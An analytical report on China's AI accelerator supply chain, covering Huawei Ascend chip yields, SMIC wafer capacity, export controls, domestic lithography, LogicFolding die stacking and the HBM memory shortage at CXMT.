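Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² each in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. In the example above, a wafer provides enough working dies for 7 of the larger chips or 25 of the smaller ones. Each smaller chip contains 40% less silicon, but the wafer produces about twice as much working silicon in total.

Huawei uses two 400 mm² dies per chip instead of one 800 mm² die because it can test the smaller dies before packaging and discard only the bad ones. This gives it three times as many working chips per wafer.

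Transistor capacity fell less than silicon area did, because N+3 is denser than N+2. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply that a cell shrank by about 18% between the two processes. The 950's 800 mm² of compute silicon can therefore hold as many transistors as about 980 mm² on N+2. That is still roughly a quarter fewer than the 910C's 1,330 mm² can hold.

McGuire sees the weaker 950 as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC. He thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority of the 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. If so, the 950 would be less powerful because it is the first Ascend chip that had to depend on what SMIC can make in quantity.

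Both explanations imply that SMIC could not make 665 mm² dies at an acceptable cost, but they differ on whether the smaller dies solved the problem. Huawei now sells computing time on clusters of 950s, which counts against the most pessimistic version of McGuire's reading, though a few working clusters are little evidence of what the chips cost to make. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, will be a better test. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make it on N+3 as well, so most of its doubled performance has to come from larger dies or more of them. If Huawei ships it in large numbers, SMIC's yields must be tolerable.

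### How many advanced wafers China can make

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these estimates conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put the whole country's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, presumably per month. The estimates may differ because the first measures what the installed machines could process and the second measures what the factories produced.

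Nikkei's sources also said the government was aiming for 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some said it wanted another 500,000 by 2030. The first target is ambitious. The second is hard to believe because, by the rough calculation above, it would require about 170 additional DUV machines of the quality that ASML, the Dutch market leader, supplies.

Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry. Several manufacturers linked to Huawei are also preparing to make advanced chips, including PengXinWei, which runs pilot production lines for Huawei. Patel and colleagues rank Huawei as the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, with $7.3 billion of purchases. They cite reports that Huawei's own factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026,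 but there is no good evidence yet that this has happened.

### Who gets the wafers

SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, when SMIC shifted capacity towards Chinese customers. These figures cover all of SMIC's factories, most of which use older processes. The AI-related demand that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out was for supporting parts such as power and controller chips, not accelerators.

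The evidence of a shortage at 7 nm is more direct. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. Cambricon planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up from roughly 142,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by giving other important customers fewer. TrendForce relays reports that Cambricon's supply was disrupted in late 2025 and that its Siyuan 690 was delayed from the end of that year to the second half of 2026.

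Much of the competition for SMIC's wafers comes from phone processors. At the yields in the example, making 10 million of them takes about 31,000 wafers, enough for nearly 800,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Patel and colleagues say SMIC chose phone chips for commercial reasons, since they yield much better than Ascend dies and so were a better use of its wafers in 2025.

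They also argued that Huawei could cut back on phone chips without harming China's phone industry, because Xiaomi and Oppo could still order from TSMC. Those companies now need an American licence for advanced chips. If the United States refuses to grant one, they may also compete for capacity at SMIC.

The Ascend line itself needs few wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Even at a yield of 35%, that takes about 42,000 wafers, or 3,500 a month. This is 6% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026 and less than a fifth of Nikkei's lower figure. Wafers are therefore probably not Huawei's main constraint this year, and Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both consider memory a tighter one. Wafers are likely to be scarcer for Cambricon and Alibaba, which can't count on the same priority at SMIC. They have the most to gain if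 Hua Hong gets the licensed processes working.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of American tools to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, which cover the newer DUV machines.

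The controls have stopped SMIC from using EUV, but they haven't stopped it from expanding. Patel and colleagues identified several weaknesses as of September 2025:

- ASML could still sell an older DUV machine, the NXT:1980, to China and even to certain SMIC sites, although it is good enough for 7 nm chips.
- The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its own equipment rules, and their governments often follow months later or never. Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of equipment.
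- Japan and the Netherlands did not have matching rules on re-exports, so restricted tools could reach China through a third country.

Stockpiled machines still need spare parts and maintenance. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Shilov described an earlier period when foreign suppliers were reluctant to service advanced machines in China because they feared American sanctions. This led to more breakdowns and defective chips. Restricting servicing could therefore reduce output even at factories that already have all the machines they need.

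### China's own lithography machines

China has made more progress with other chipmaking tools than with lithography. Multiple patterning relies heavily on machines that deposit and etch thin films, and Chinese companies now sell these in large numbers. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production of lithography machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

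The five are immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC needs this type for 7 nm chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese production has moved past prototypes towards limited commercial use. If the machines were as fast and reliable as ASML's, each year's five would add capacity for about 15,000 advanced wafers a month, a useful increase. New machines are unlikely to perform that well at first.

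Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to adopt their tools, but the suppliers' flagship machine isn't fully Chinese. It uses lenses from Zeiss, a German company that sells them only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Production of the machine can't grow much unless its manufacturer finds more of these lenses or a Chinese company learns to make them.

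A Chinese EUV machine is much further away. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. The light is usually produced by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser tens of thousands of times a second. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James reports that the prototype had not made any chips by August 2026.

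In October 2026, Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source that it says is 90% Chinese and produces 15 watts. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce roughly 500 watts. How many wafers a machine can expose per hour depends mainly on this power, so one that handles 200 wafers an hour at 500 watts would handle about six at 15 watts.

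Li (2026) puts a Chinese EUV light source three to five years from mass production in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Jo (2026) is similarly cautious about China's overall EUV programme in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

Yu (2026) is more hopeful about the chips themselves in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*. Closing the gap that early is plausible for the number of advanced wafers, which China can increase with DUV machines it already owns or can still buy, but much less plausible for transistor density. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030, so SMIC will probably have to develop both N+4 and N+5 without them.

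## Packaging and stacking dies

SMIC can't make its transistors much smaller before 2030, so Huawei needs other ways to get more of them into a chip. It can put more dies side by side in one package or stack them. Neither method needs EUV machines, so China is closer to the leaders here than in lithography. But TSMC can already build larger packages than any Huawei sells, and Nvidia expects to ship a stacked accelerator about two years before Huawei does.

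### Side-by-side packaging, step by step

TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work:

1. A factory makes interposers on a silicon wafer. It prints layers of copper wiring and adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that carry signals and power down through the silicon. The wiring is coarse by the standards of logic chips, so older lithography machines are good enough.
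2. The packaging firm tests the logic dies and memory stacks and discards the bad ones.
3. It places the good ones on the interposers and joins them with microbumps, which are tiny balls of solder.
4. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vias are exposed, and cuts the interposers apart.
5. It solders each interposer to a substrate, a small circuit board with connections wide enough for an ordinary server board, and tests the result.

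Packaging also causes faults, so the overall yield is the die yield multiplied by the packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. At the defect rate used earlier for SMIC, a wafer provides enough good dies for 25 Ascend 950s, of which 20 would work after packaging.

Larger packages have more parts that can fail. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts is attached correctly 97.8% of the time, all ten are attached correctly in 80% of packages. With 15 parts, the same success rate per part gives a yield of 72%.

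Each failure also costs more, because the firm usually has to throw away everything in the package. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, a failed 910C wastes about $1,900 of memory. A failed Ascend 960DT, with 288 GB, would waste $4,300.

### How much silicon fits in a package

Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation implies a fourfold gain from the Ascend 950 to the 970. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use SMIC's N+4 process, which is only about 20% denser than N+3. That leaves a factor of 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2), most of which has to come from larger dies or more of them.

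Some of it could come from better design. After adjusting for area and density, Nvidia's B300 is still about 1.6 times as fast as the 950DT at FP8. If Huawei closed the whole gap, it would need only about twice as much silicon. If it closed none of the gap, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, or nearly seven dies of the 950's size.

The table compares such a chip with the largest packages on TSMC's CoWoS roadmap. The Huawei rows are rough estimates that add up the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks, counting each stack as about 110 mm². They leave out input-output dies and the gaps between parts, and the number of stacks for the 970, eight, is a guess.

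| | Year | Area (mm²) | Multiple of the maximum die size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2,200 | 2.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,200 | 1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 970, if all the gain comes from silicon | 2028 | 3,600 | 4.2 |
| TSMC's largest package | 2026 | 4,700 | 5.5 |
| TSMC's largest package | 2027 | 8,100 | 9.5 |
| TSMC's largest package | 2028 | 11,900 | 14 |

So in 2028 Huawei would need a package somewhat smaller than TSMC's largest in 2026. That is much shorter than SMIC's eight-year lag in transistor density.

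China has the companies to attempt it. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for other firms for decades, and Tongfu's customers include AMD. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, specialises in advanced packaging, including the interposer type. None of them has published a size roadmap like TSMC's, so Huawei's products are the best guide to what they can make. The 910C suggests they can manage about 2.6 times the maximum die size, if its parts share one interposer. (Two interposers, one for each logic die, would each be half as large and easier to make.)

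TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. This argument is sound, and the Ascend 950 is built that way. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley, quoted in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), says the "effective gap" with Nvidia is narrowing, partly because of packaging. His claim is harder to accept for packaging alone, because TSMC's largest package will grow about two and a half times between 2026 and 2028.

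TSMC also faces packaging limits. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) points out that round interposer wafers restrict package size and that packages drawing several kilowatts are overwhelming conventional cooling. Nine square interposers of the 2026 size, 68 mm on a side, fit on a 300 mm wafer in a simple grid. At the 2028 size, 109 mm on a side, even a grid of four doesn't fit.

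### LogicFolding

Huawei calls its stacking method LogicFolding. Tingbo He, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, defines it in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) as dividing digital, analogue and memory circuits between vertically stacked layers. A single block, such as a processor core, can be split between two dies.

Solder bumps are too large and too far apart for this. Huawei instead uses hybrid bonding, which *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) compares to welding. Each wafer has a flat oxide surface with small copper pads set into it. A machine aligns two wafers face to face and presses them together. When it heats them, the oxide surfaces bond and the copper pads expand and fuse.

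The first folded chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei's papers call Kirin 2026. Its pads are 1.5 micrometres apart. At that spacing, a die of its size would fit about 54 million pads, close to the 50 million Huawei reports. The same die would fit about 75,000 microbumps spaced 40 micrometres apart.

Folding shortens the chip's wires. A signal that once had to travel a few hundred micrometres across the die can instead travel a few micrometres to the other layer. Huawei says wires on the folded paths became 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths, the slow routes that limit a chip's clock rate. Shorter wires hold less charge, so they need less time and energy to switch.

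### Do tests confirm the Kirin's gains?

TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) covered the launch on 7 September. Huawei claims the chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the unfolded Kirin 9030 Pro, uses 41% less power in its main processor core at equal performance, and has a 13% higher peak clock rate (3.1 GHz against 2.75 GHz).

Tests broadly support the claims about power and speed. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reports that the Chinese reviewer Geekerwan found the CPU drew over 30% less power than its predecessor at the same clock rate. Huawei measured something slightly different, but this result is consistent with its claim. The single-core score rose 14%, close to the increase in clock rate, although the phone's software limited the clock rate during the test. The AI block reached 67.7 trillion operations per second, compared with Huawei's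 claim of 70 and the previous chip's 29.

The chip is still well behind Apple's A19 Pro, scoring 1,813 on the single-core test compared with the A19 Pro's 3,421. The research firm Bernstein thinks folding has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

Most of the power saving comes from lower voltage. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives the core's voltage as 0.9 V, down from 1.1 V, and Huawei says the core matches its predecessor's performance at a 9% lower clock rate. Since power varies with the square of the voltage, these two changes alone cut power by 39% ((0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × 0.91 ≈ 0.61), nearly all of the claimed 41%. The shorter wires probably helped mainly by letting the core do the same work at a lower voltage.

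The density claim is the most misleading, although its arithmetic is correct. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of only one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports die photographs by Kurnal Insights showing two dies of about 121 mm² each. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². The new chip therefore covers 14% less area than the Kirin 9030 but contains 72% more silicon.

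Huawei also estimates density with a formula that gives higher figures than the one used earlier for SMIC and TSMC. It divides 2 by the product of the gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) and the height of a standard cell. Ahmad and Wagner measured these at 57 and 228 nm in the Kirin 9030, so Huawei's formula gives 154 million transistors per mm² for a process they rate at 113 million. On their scale, Huawei's 238 million for the folded chip would be about 174 million.

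TechSoda also reports SemiAnalysis' objection that counting by footprint inflates the score of any stacked chip. By the same method, AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, would score 460 million.

### How much logic Huawei has folded

Teardowns confirm that the Kirin has two dies joined by copper hybrid bonding, but the stacking is less ambitious than the name LogicFolding suggests. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports Geekerwan's finding that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits, while the lower die holds cache and input-output circuits. SMIC appears to make the upper die on N+3, and the lower die is apparently on the older N+2.

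Each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, for example, most of the execution units sit on top, with the caches directly below the circuits that read from them. AMD also sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, though with far fewer connections. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. Huawei calls this version "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected paths.

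The Kirin is good evidence that Chinese manufacturers can bond two dies with very fine connections and sell the result, but much weaker evidence that they can stack one busy layer of logic on another, which Huawei would need for a large gain in arithmetic performance. Simpler stacking could still help an accelerator. For example, moving the Ascend 950's shared cache to a lower die would free space on the upper die for matrix cells.

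TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* finds "little new" in the idea, and TechInsights' *Chip Observer* reports that Apple's M5 Pro already uses TSMC's face-to-face hybrid bonding. But Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents, which suggests that at least one company with access to better processes sees some value in them.

### The yield penalty

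Bonding two whole wafers joins each die to the one opposite it, even if either is defective. If each die works with probability *y*, both work with probability *y*². In Epoch AI's example, which uses the yields given earlier, both dies work in 49% of phone-sized pairs (70% × 70%) and about 1.4% of 800 mm² pairs (12% × 12%).

The table extends the example to the Ascend 950's die, using the earlier SMIC wafer counts. It excludes bonding faults.

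| Die area | Yield of one die | Good pairs if bonded untested | Good stacks from two wafers, untested | Good stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | 49% | 225 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 18 | 51 |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 12% | 1.4% | 1 | 8 |

The last column is for die-to-wafer bonding, in which the factory tests both wafers, cuts up the top one, and places its good dies only on good dies below. Removing the squared penalty this way makes little difference for phone chips but raises output eightfold for the largest dies.

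Huawei bonds whole wafers because folding works well only when the pads are about 1.5 micrometres apart or less, and machines that place dies one at a time are less precise than machines that align whole wafers. Placing dies individually would improve on the poor yields of whole-wafer bonding, but the connections would have to be sparser.

Huawei could lose fewer stacks by adding spare cores, which would raise the yield of a 400 mm² die to nearly 60% in the earlier example and make about 35% of untested pairs usable. It could also build an accelerator from several small stacks instead of one large one. Six phone-sized stacks cover about the same area as a maximum-size die, and Huawei could test each one before placing it on an interposer. The 1.4% figure is therefore a reason to avoid one particular design, not a forecast for a folded Ascend. However, small stacks need more links between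 them, and those links take up space and use power.

Huawei claims a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy", but this seems to refer to the bonds, not to finished chips. IT之家 reports speculation that the overall yield may still be low, because only Huawei's most expensive phones have the new chip. Ordinary marketing could explain the chip's limited release equally well.

### Heat, power and alignment in large chips

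A 121 mm² phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 8 watts per square centimetre. An Ascend 950 card draws up to 600 watts, or roughly 75 watts per square centimetre of compute die, even without a second die stacked on top.

The folded Kirin runs cooler than its predecessor at matched performance, which is Huawei's main answer to worries about heat. Its AI block does the same work with 66% less power, but it has four large cores instead of one large and two small, so each can run slowly at low voltage. At full speed, power per square millimetre is higher than the old chip's. The full-speed result is more relevant to data centres, whose operators want as much work as possible from an expensive accelerator.

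Another difficulty is that the signal processor on the same chip uses about a quarter more power per square millimetre, because its footprint shrank by 40% while its power fell by only 25%. Huawei reports that it has already solved this in next year's version.

Where the heat arises also matters. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) identifies hotspots lying on top of each other as the dominant problem in stacked logic. It cites an analysis of a commercial processor in which naively folding the design into a stack increased thermal stress, but careful placement greatly reduced that increase. Designers have less freedom to separate hotspots in an AI accelerator than in a phone chip, because the matrix units fill much of the die and all work at once.

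Electricity has to reach the upper die through the lower one. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias in the Kirin, and the space around them takes up about 8% of the lower die. An accelerator needs roughly nine times as much current per square millimetre at a similar voltage. If that area grew in proportion, it would take up most of the lower die. Huawei plans instead to deliver power from the back of the die and put voltage regulators inside the package.

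Alignment depends more on the wafers than on the dies. The two wafers must line up to within half a micrometre across 300 mm. If one is a degree warmer than the other, its edge shifts by about 0.4 micrometres, which uses up most of the tolerance. Wafers also bow, and a speck of dust can hold them apart across many neighbouring pads. A larger die has more pads, so a fault is more likely, although spare connections can repair some faults.

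Folding could also make it harder to keep an accelerator supplied with data. If a die's sides double in length, its area quadruples, but its edge, where memory and network links attach, only doubles. Stacking logic adds arithmetic capacity without adding any edge. Huawei's long-term plan is to bond memory to the face of the logic, so that bandwidth can grow with area too.

### China's advantages in bonding

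YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, already uses hybrid bonding in its products, so China has some experience with the technique. Epoch AI cautions that flash memory is much easier to stack than active logic because it runs cool and tolerates defects.

The tools for stacking dies are also easier to get than lithography machines. According to Epoch AI, export controls don't specifically cover wafer bonders, die bonders or the machines that check alignment. EV Group of Austria is the leading supplier of wafer bonders. Controls do cover the tools that fill TSVs with copper, and they partly cover the tools that etch TSVs. Etching and filling matter most for stacks of three or more layers. The Entity List also restricts what American suppliers can sell to Huawei.

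B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan disagrees about die bonders. TechSoda quotes Yang as saying that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control exports of these machines, and that this is why Huawei bonds whole wafers. Sales figures fit Epoch AI's account better. China's share of revenue at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of die bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though Besi sells other machines as well. Huawei's need for precision would also explain why it bonds whole wafers, even if there were no export controls.

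China is preparing for tighter rules in any case. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Piotech supplies bonding tools too.

### The timetable

Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an accelerator around 2030, in the Ascend 990. Until then it will refine the method on phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. The next Kirin already exists as test silicon with pads 1 micrometre apart. Huawei's roadmap also includes coarser kinds of stacking for accelerators before 2030, so an Ascend with cache on a second die could arrive earlier.

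Nvidia expects to release its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI calculates that two A16 layers would hold over 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, nearly four times as many as an unfolded Ascend on N+4. If the lower die used the older N3P process instead, the total would still be about 475 million.

Epoch AI also concludes that folding could let Huawei keep pace with the density of TSMC's unstacked processes until 2030. This seems too generous, because it relies on Huawei's way of counting. Huawei's target of 292 million for 2030 is about 215 million on Ahmad and Wagner's scale, slightly less than the 224 million TSMC already achieves with N3P in a single layer. The same conversion turns the 2031 target of 400 million into about 295 million.

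Folding also needs roughly twice as much silicon for a given footprint. Huawei can probably spare the extra silicon while memory, not wafers, limits its output, but doing so would be harder once memory supply improves.

Nvidia's first stacked accelerator could be delayed, as its denser Rubin Ultra racks reportedly have been. If the delay were two years, both companies would release their first stacked accelerators at about the same time, with Nvidia's made on a much denser process.

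## High-bandwidth memory

China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production of AI accelerators more than its shortage of advanced wafers does. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, and Chinese firms have nearly used up the foreign memory they bought before the rules took effect. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is starting to produce a replacement, but most of this replacement memory doesn't work. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 with the shortage in mind.

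### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack usually holds 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer and adds through-silicon vias, which will carry power and data up the stack.
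2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds away the back until the vias show. The wafer starts out 775 micrometres thick and ends up at around 50, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
3. It adds tiny solder bumps, tests the dies and cuts the wafer up.
4. A bonding machine stacks good dies on the base die, and heat melts the bumps to join them.

SK Hynix melts the solder of a whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron heat and press each layer in turn, with a film between layers. TrendForce reports that the resin method conducts heat about twice as well as the film method, which helps because DRAM tolerates heat poorly.

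A stack is fast because it sends data over many wires at once. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, each carrying up to 6.4 billion bits per second, so it delivers up to about 820 GB/s (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8). The newer HBM3E has the same number of wires but runs them faster.

Every layer adds a risk of ruining the whole stack. If each bond works with probability *p*, a stack of *n* memory dies on a base die works with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per bond, 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks work. At 95.6% per bond, the figures fall to 70% and 58%. Small faults also add up, so a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can be too much after twelve.

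Manufacturers have to test dies before stacking them. If only 35% of dies worked and a factory stacked eight of them untested, all eight would work in about one of every 4,400 stacks.

Delivering power is also difficult, because current for the top die has to pass through all the dies below it. SK Hynix put almost six times as many power vias into its HBM3E and cut some voltage losses by up to 75%. A newcomer has to learn such techniques largely by trial and error.

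### Why bandwidth limits token generation

Because a chip has to read the model's weights again for every token it writes, memory bandwidth sets a minimum time, however fast the chip's arithmetic is:

minimum time per token = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

Suppose a chip must read 40 GB of weights from memory to generate each token for a single user. This takes at least 25 milliseconds on Huawei's Ascend 950PR (1.6 TB/s), 10 on its Ascend 950DT (4 TB/s) and 5 on Nvidia's B300 (8 TB/s). The user therefore gets at most 40, 100 or 200 tokens per second, respectively.

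Serving one user this way wastes most of the chip's computing capacity. If each weight takes one byte, a token needs about 80 billion operations, which the 950DT can do in 0.08 milliseconds at FP8, so it spends more than 99% of the time waiting for memory. Operators therefore batch requests from many users, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The 950DT could compute a token for about 125 users in the 10 milliseconds it needs to read the weights, and the B300 for about 280 in its 5 milliseconds.

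Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit. Batching therefore raises the B300's advantage from 2 times, the ratio of the bandwidths, to 4.5 times, the ratio of the FP8 speeds. (Batching saves less for models that use different weights for different tokens, because a large batch needs more of the weights in total.)

Cached context pulls the other way. While a model writes, the chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens of the conversation, known as the KV cache, and reads them again for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce this part:

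minimum time per token = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table is based on an assumed 2 GB of cache per user and as many users as fit in each chip's memory. Two gigabytes is plausible for a conversation of about ten thousand tokens, though the size varies a lot between models.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
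| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| One user, no cache | 25 ms per token | 10 ms | 5 ms |
| Users that fit, with 2 GB of cache each | 44 | 52 | 124 |
| Time per token with all of them | 80 ms | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Total tokens per second | 550 | about 1,440 | about 3,440 |

With long conversations, memory is the bottleneck again, and the B300 outperforms the 950DT by a factor of 2.4. This gap is much smaller than the 6.75-fold gap in peak FP4 speed, which explains why memory matters so much to Huawei, whose logic chips are weak.

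### Export controls and the foreign stockpile

The US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) write in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that the controls also cover HBM2E. This broader description better fits Samsung's rush to ship memory before the deadline, because Epoch AI believes most of that memory was HBM2E.

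Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that the buyers acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of those in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It counts 16 GB per stack and assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 166 million GB. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million GB, including packaging losses. The remaining 45 million GB or so would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. The leftover stacks would be of little use for the 950DT, which needs larger and faster ones.

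China can also smuggle HBM. The controls ban HBM stacks sold on their own but allow chips that already contain HBM, as long as those chips stay under the performance limits. According to Patel and colleagues, intermediaries have used this gap to ship processors to China, where buyers desolder the memory.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker puts the current price of smuggled HBM at about $4,000. If that is for one 36 GB stack, the price is roughly $110 per GB, seven times what Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory. Smuggling at that price can keep a production line going, but it makes each accelerator very expensive.

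The Chinese government's priorities are good evidence that memory is the main constraint. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### CXMT's expansion

CXMT already makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM by revenue. Wang and colleagues estimate how many of its wafers will go to HBM:

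| End of year | HBM wafers per month | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports a plan for about 60,000 HBM wafers a month, twice the 2026 figure in the table, but it is a weaker source.

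CXMT has a strong commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that its ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as its HBM and earns much higher margins during the current memory shortage. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues' forecast therefore assumes that the Chinese government will push the company to make more HBM.

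Equipment is less of an obstacle for CXMT than for SMIC. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and in September 2025 it could still buy leading via-making machines from Japanese suppliers. The best bonding machines are restricted, but Patel and colleagues think older ones can do the work, though more slowly, without adding much cost.

### CXMT's yields

*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the company who put the yield of its HBM3E at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

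Wang and colleagues published a model in June that gives a similar figure. For 8-layer HBM3, they assume that 35% of CXMT's memory dies work and that 70% of the stacks made from good dies work, for a combined yield of about 25%. If each bond is equally likely to fail, the combined yield for 12-layer stacks would be about 20%. In this model, most of the loss comes from making the dies, but Wang and colleagues consider stacking the major obstacle as CXMT moves to taller stacks.

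Low yields cancel out much of CXMT's capacity. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a 16-gigabit die takes up about 100 mm², and a wafer holds around 640 of them. With a 70% yield, each wafer provides enough working dies for 56 stacks of eight. With a 25% yield, it provides enough for 20, so CXMT would need 2.8 times as many wafers for the same output.

CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the generation Nvidia used in the H100 in 2022, according to one of Reuters' sources. Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 by July 2026, so CXMT is nominally one generation behind but about two behind in performance.

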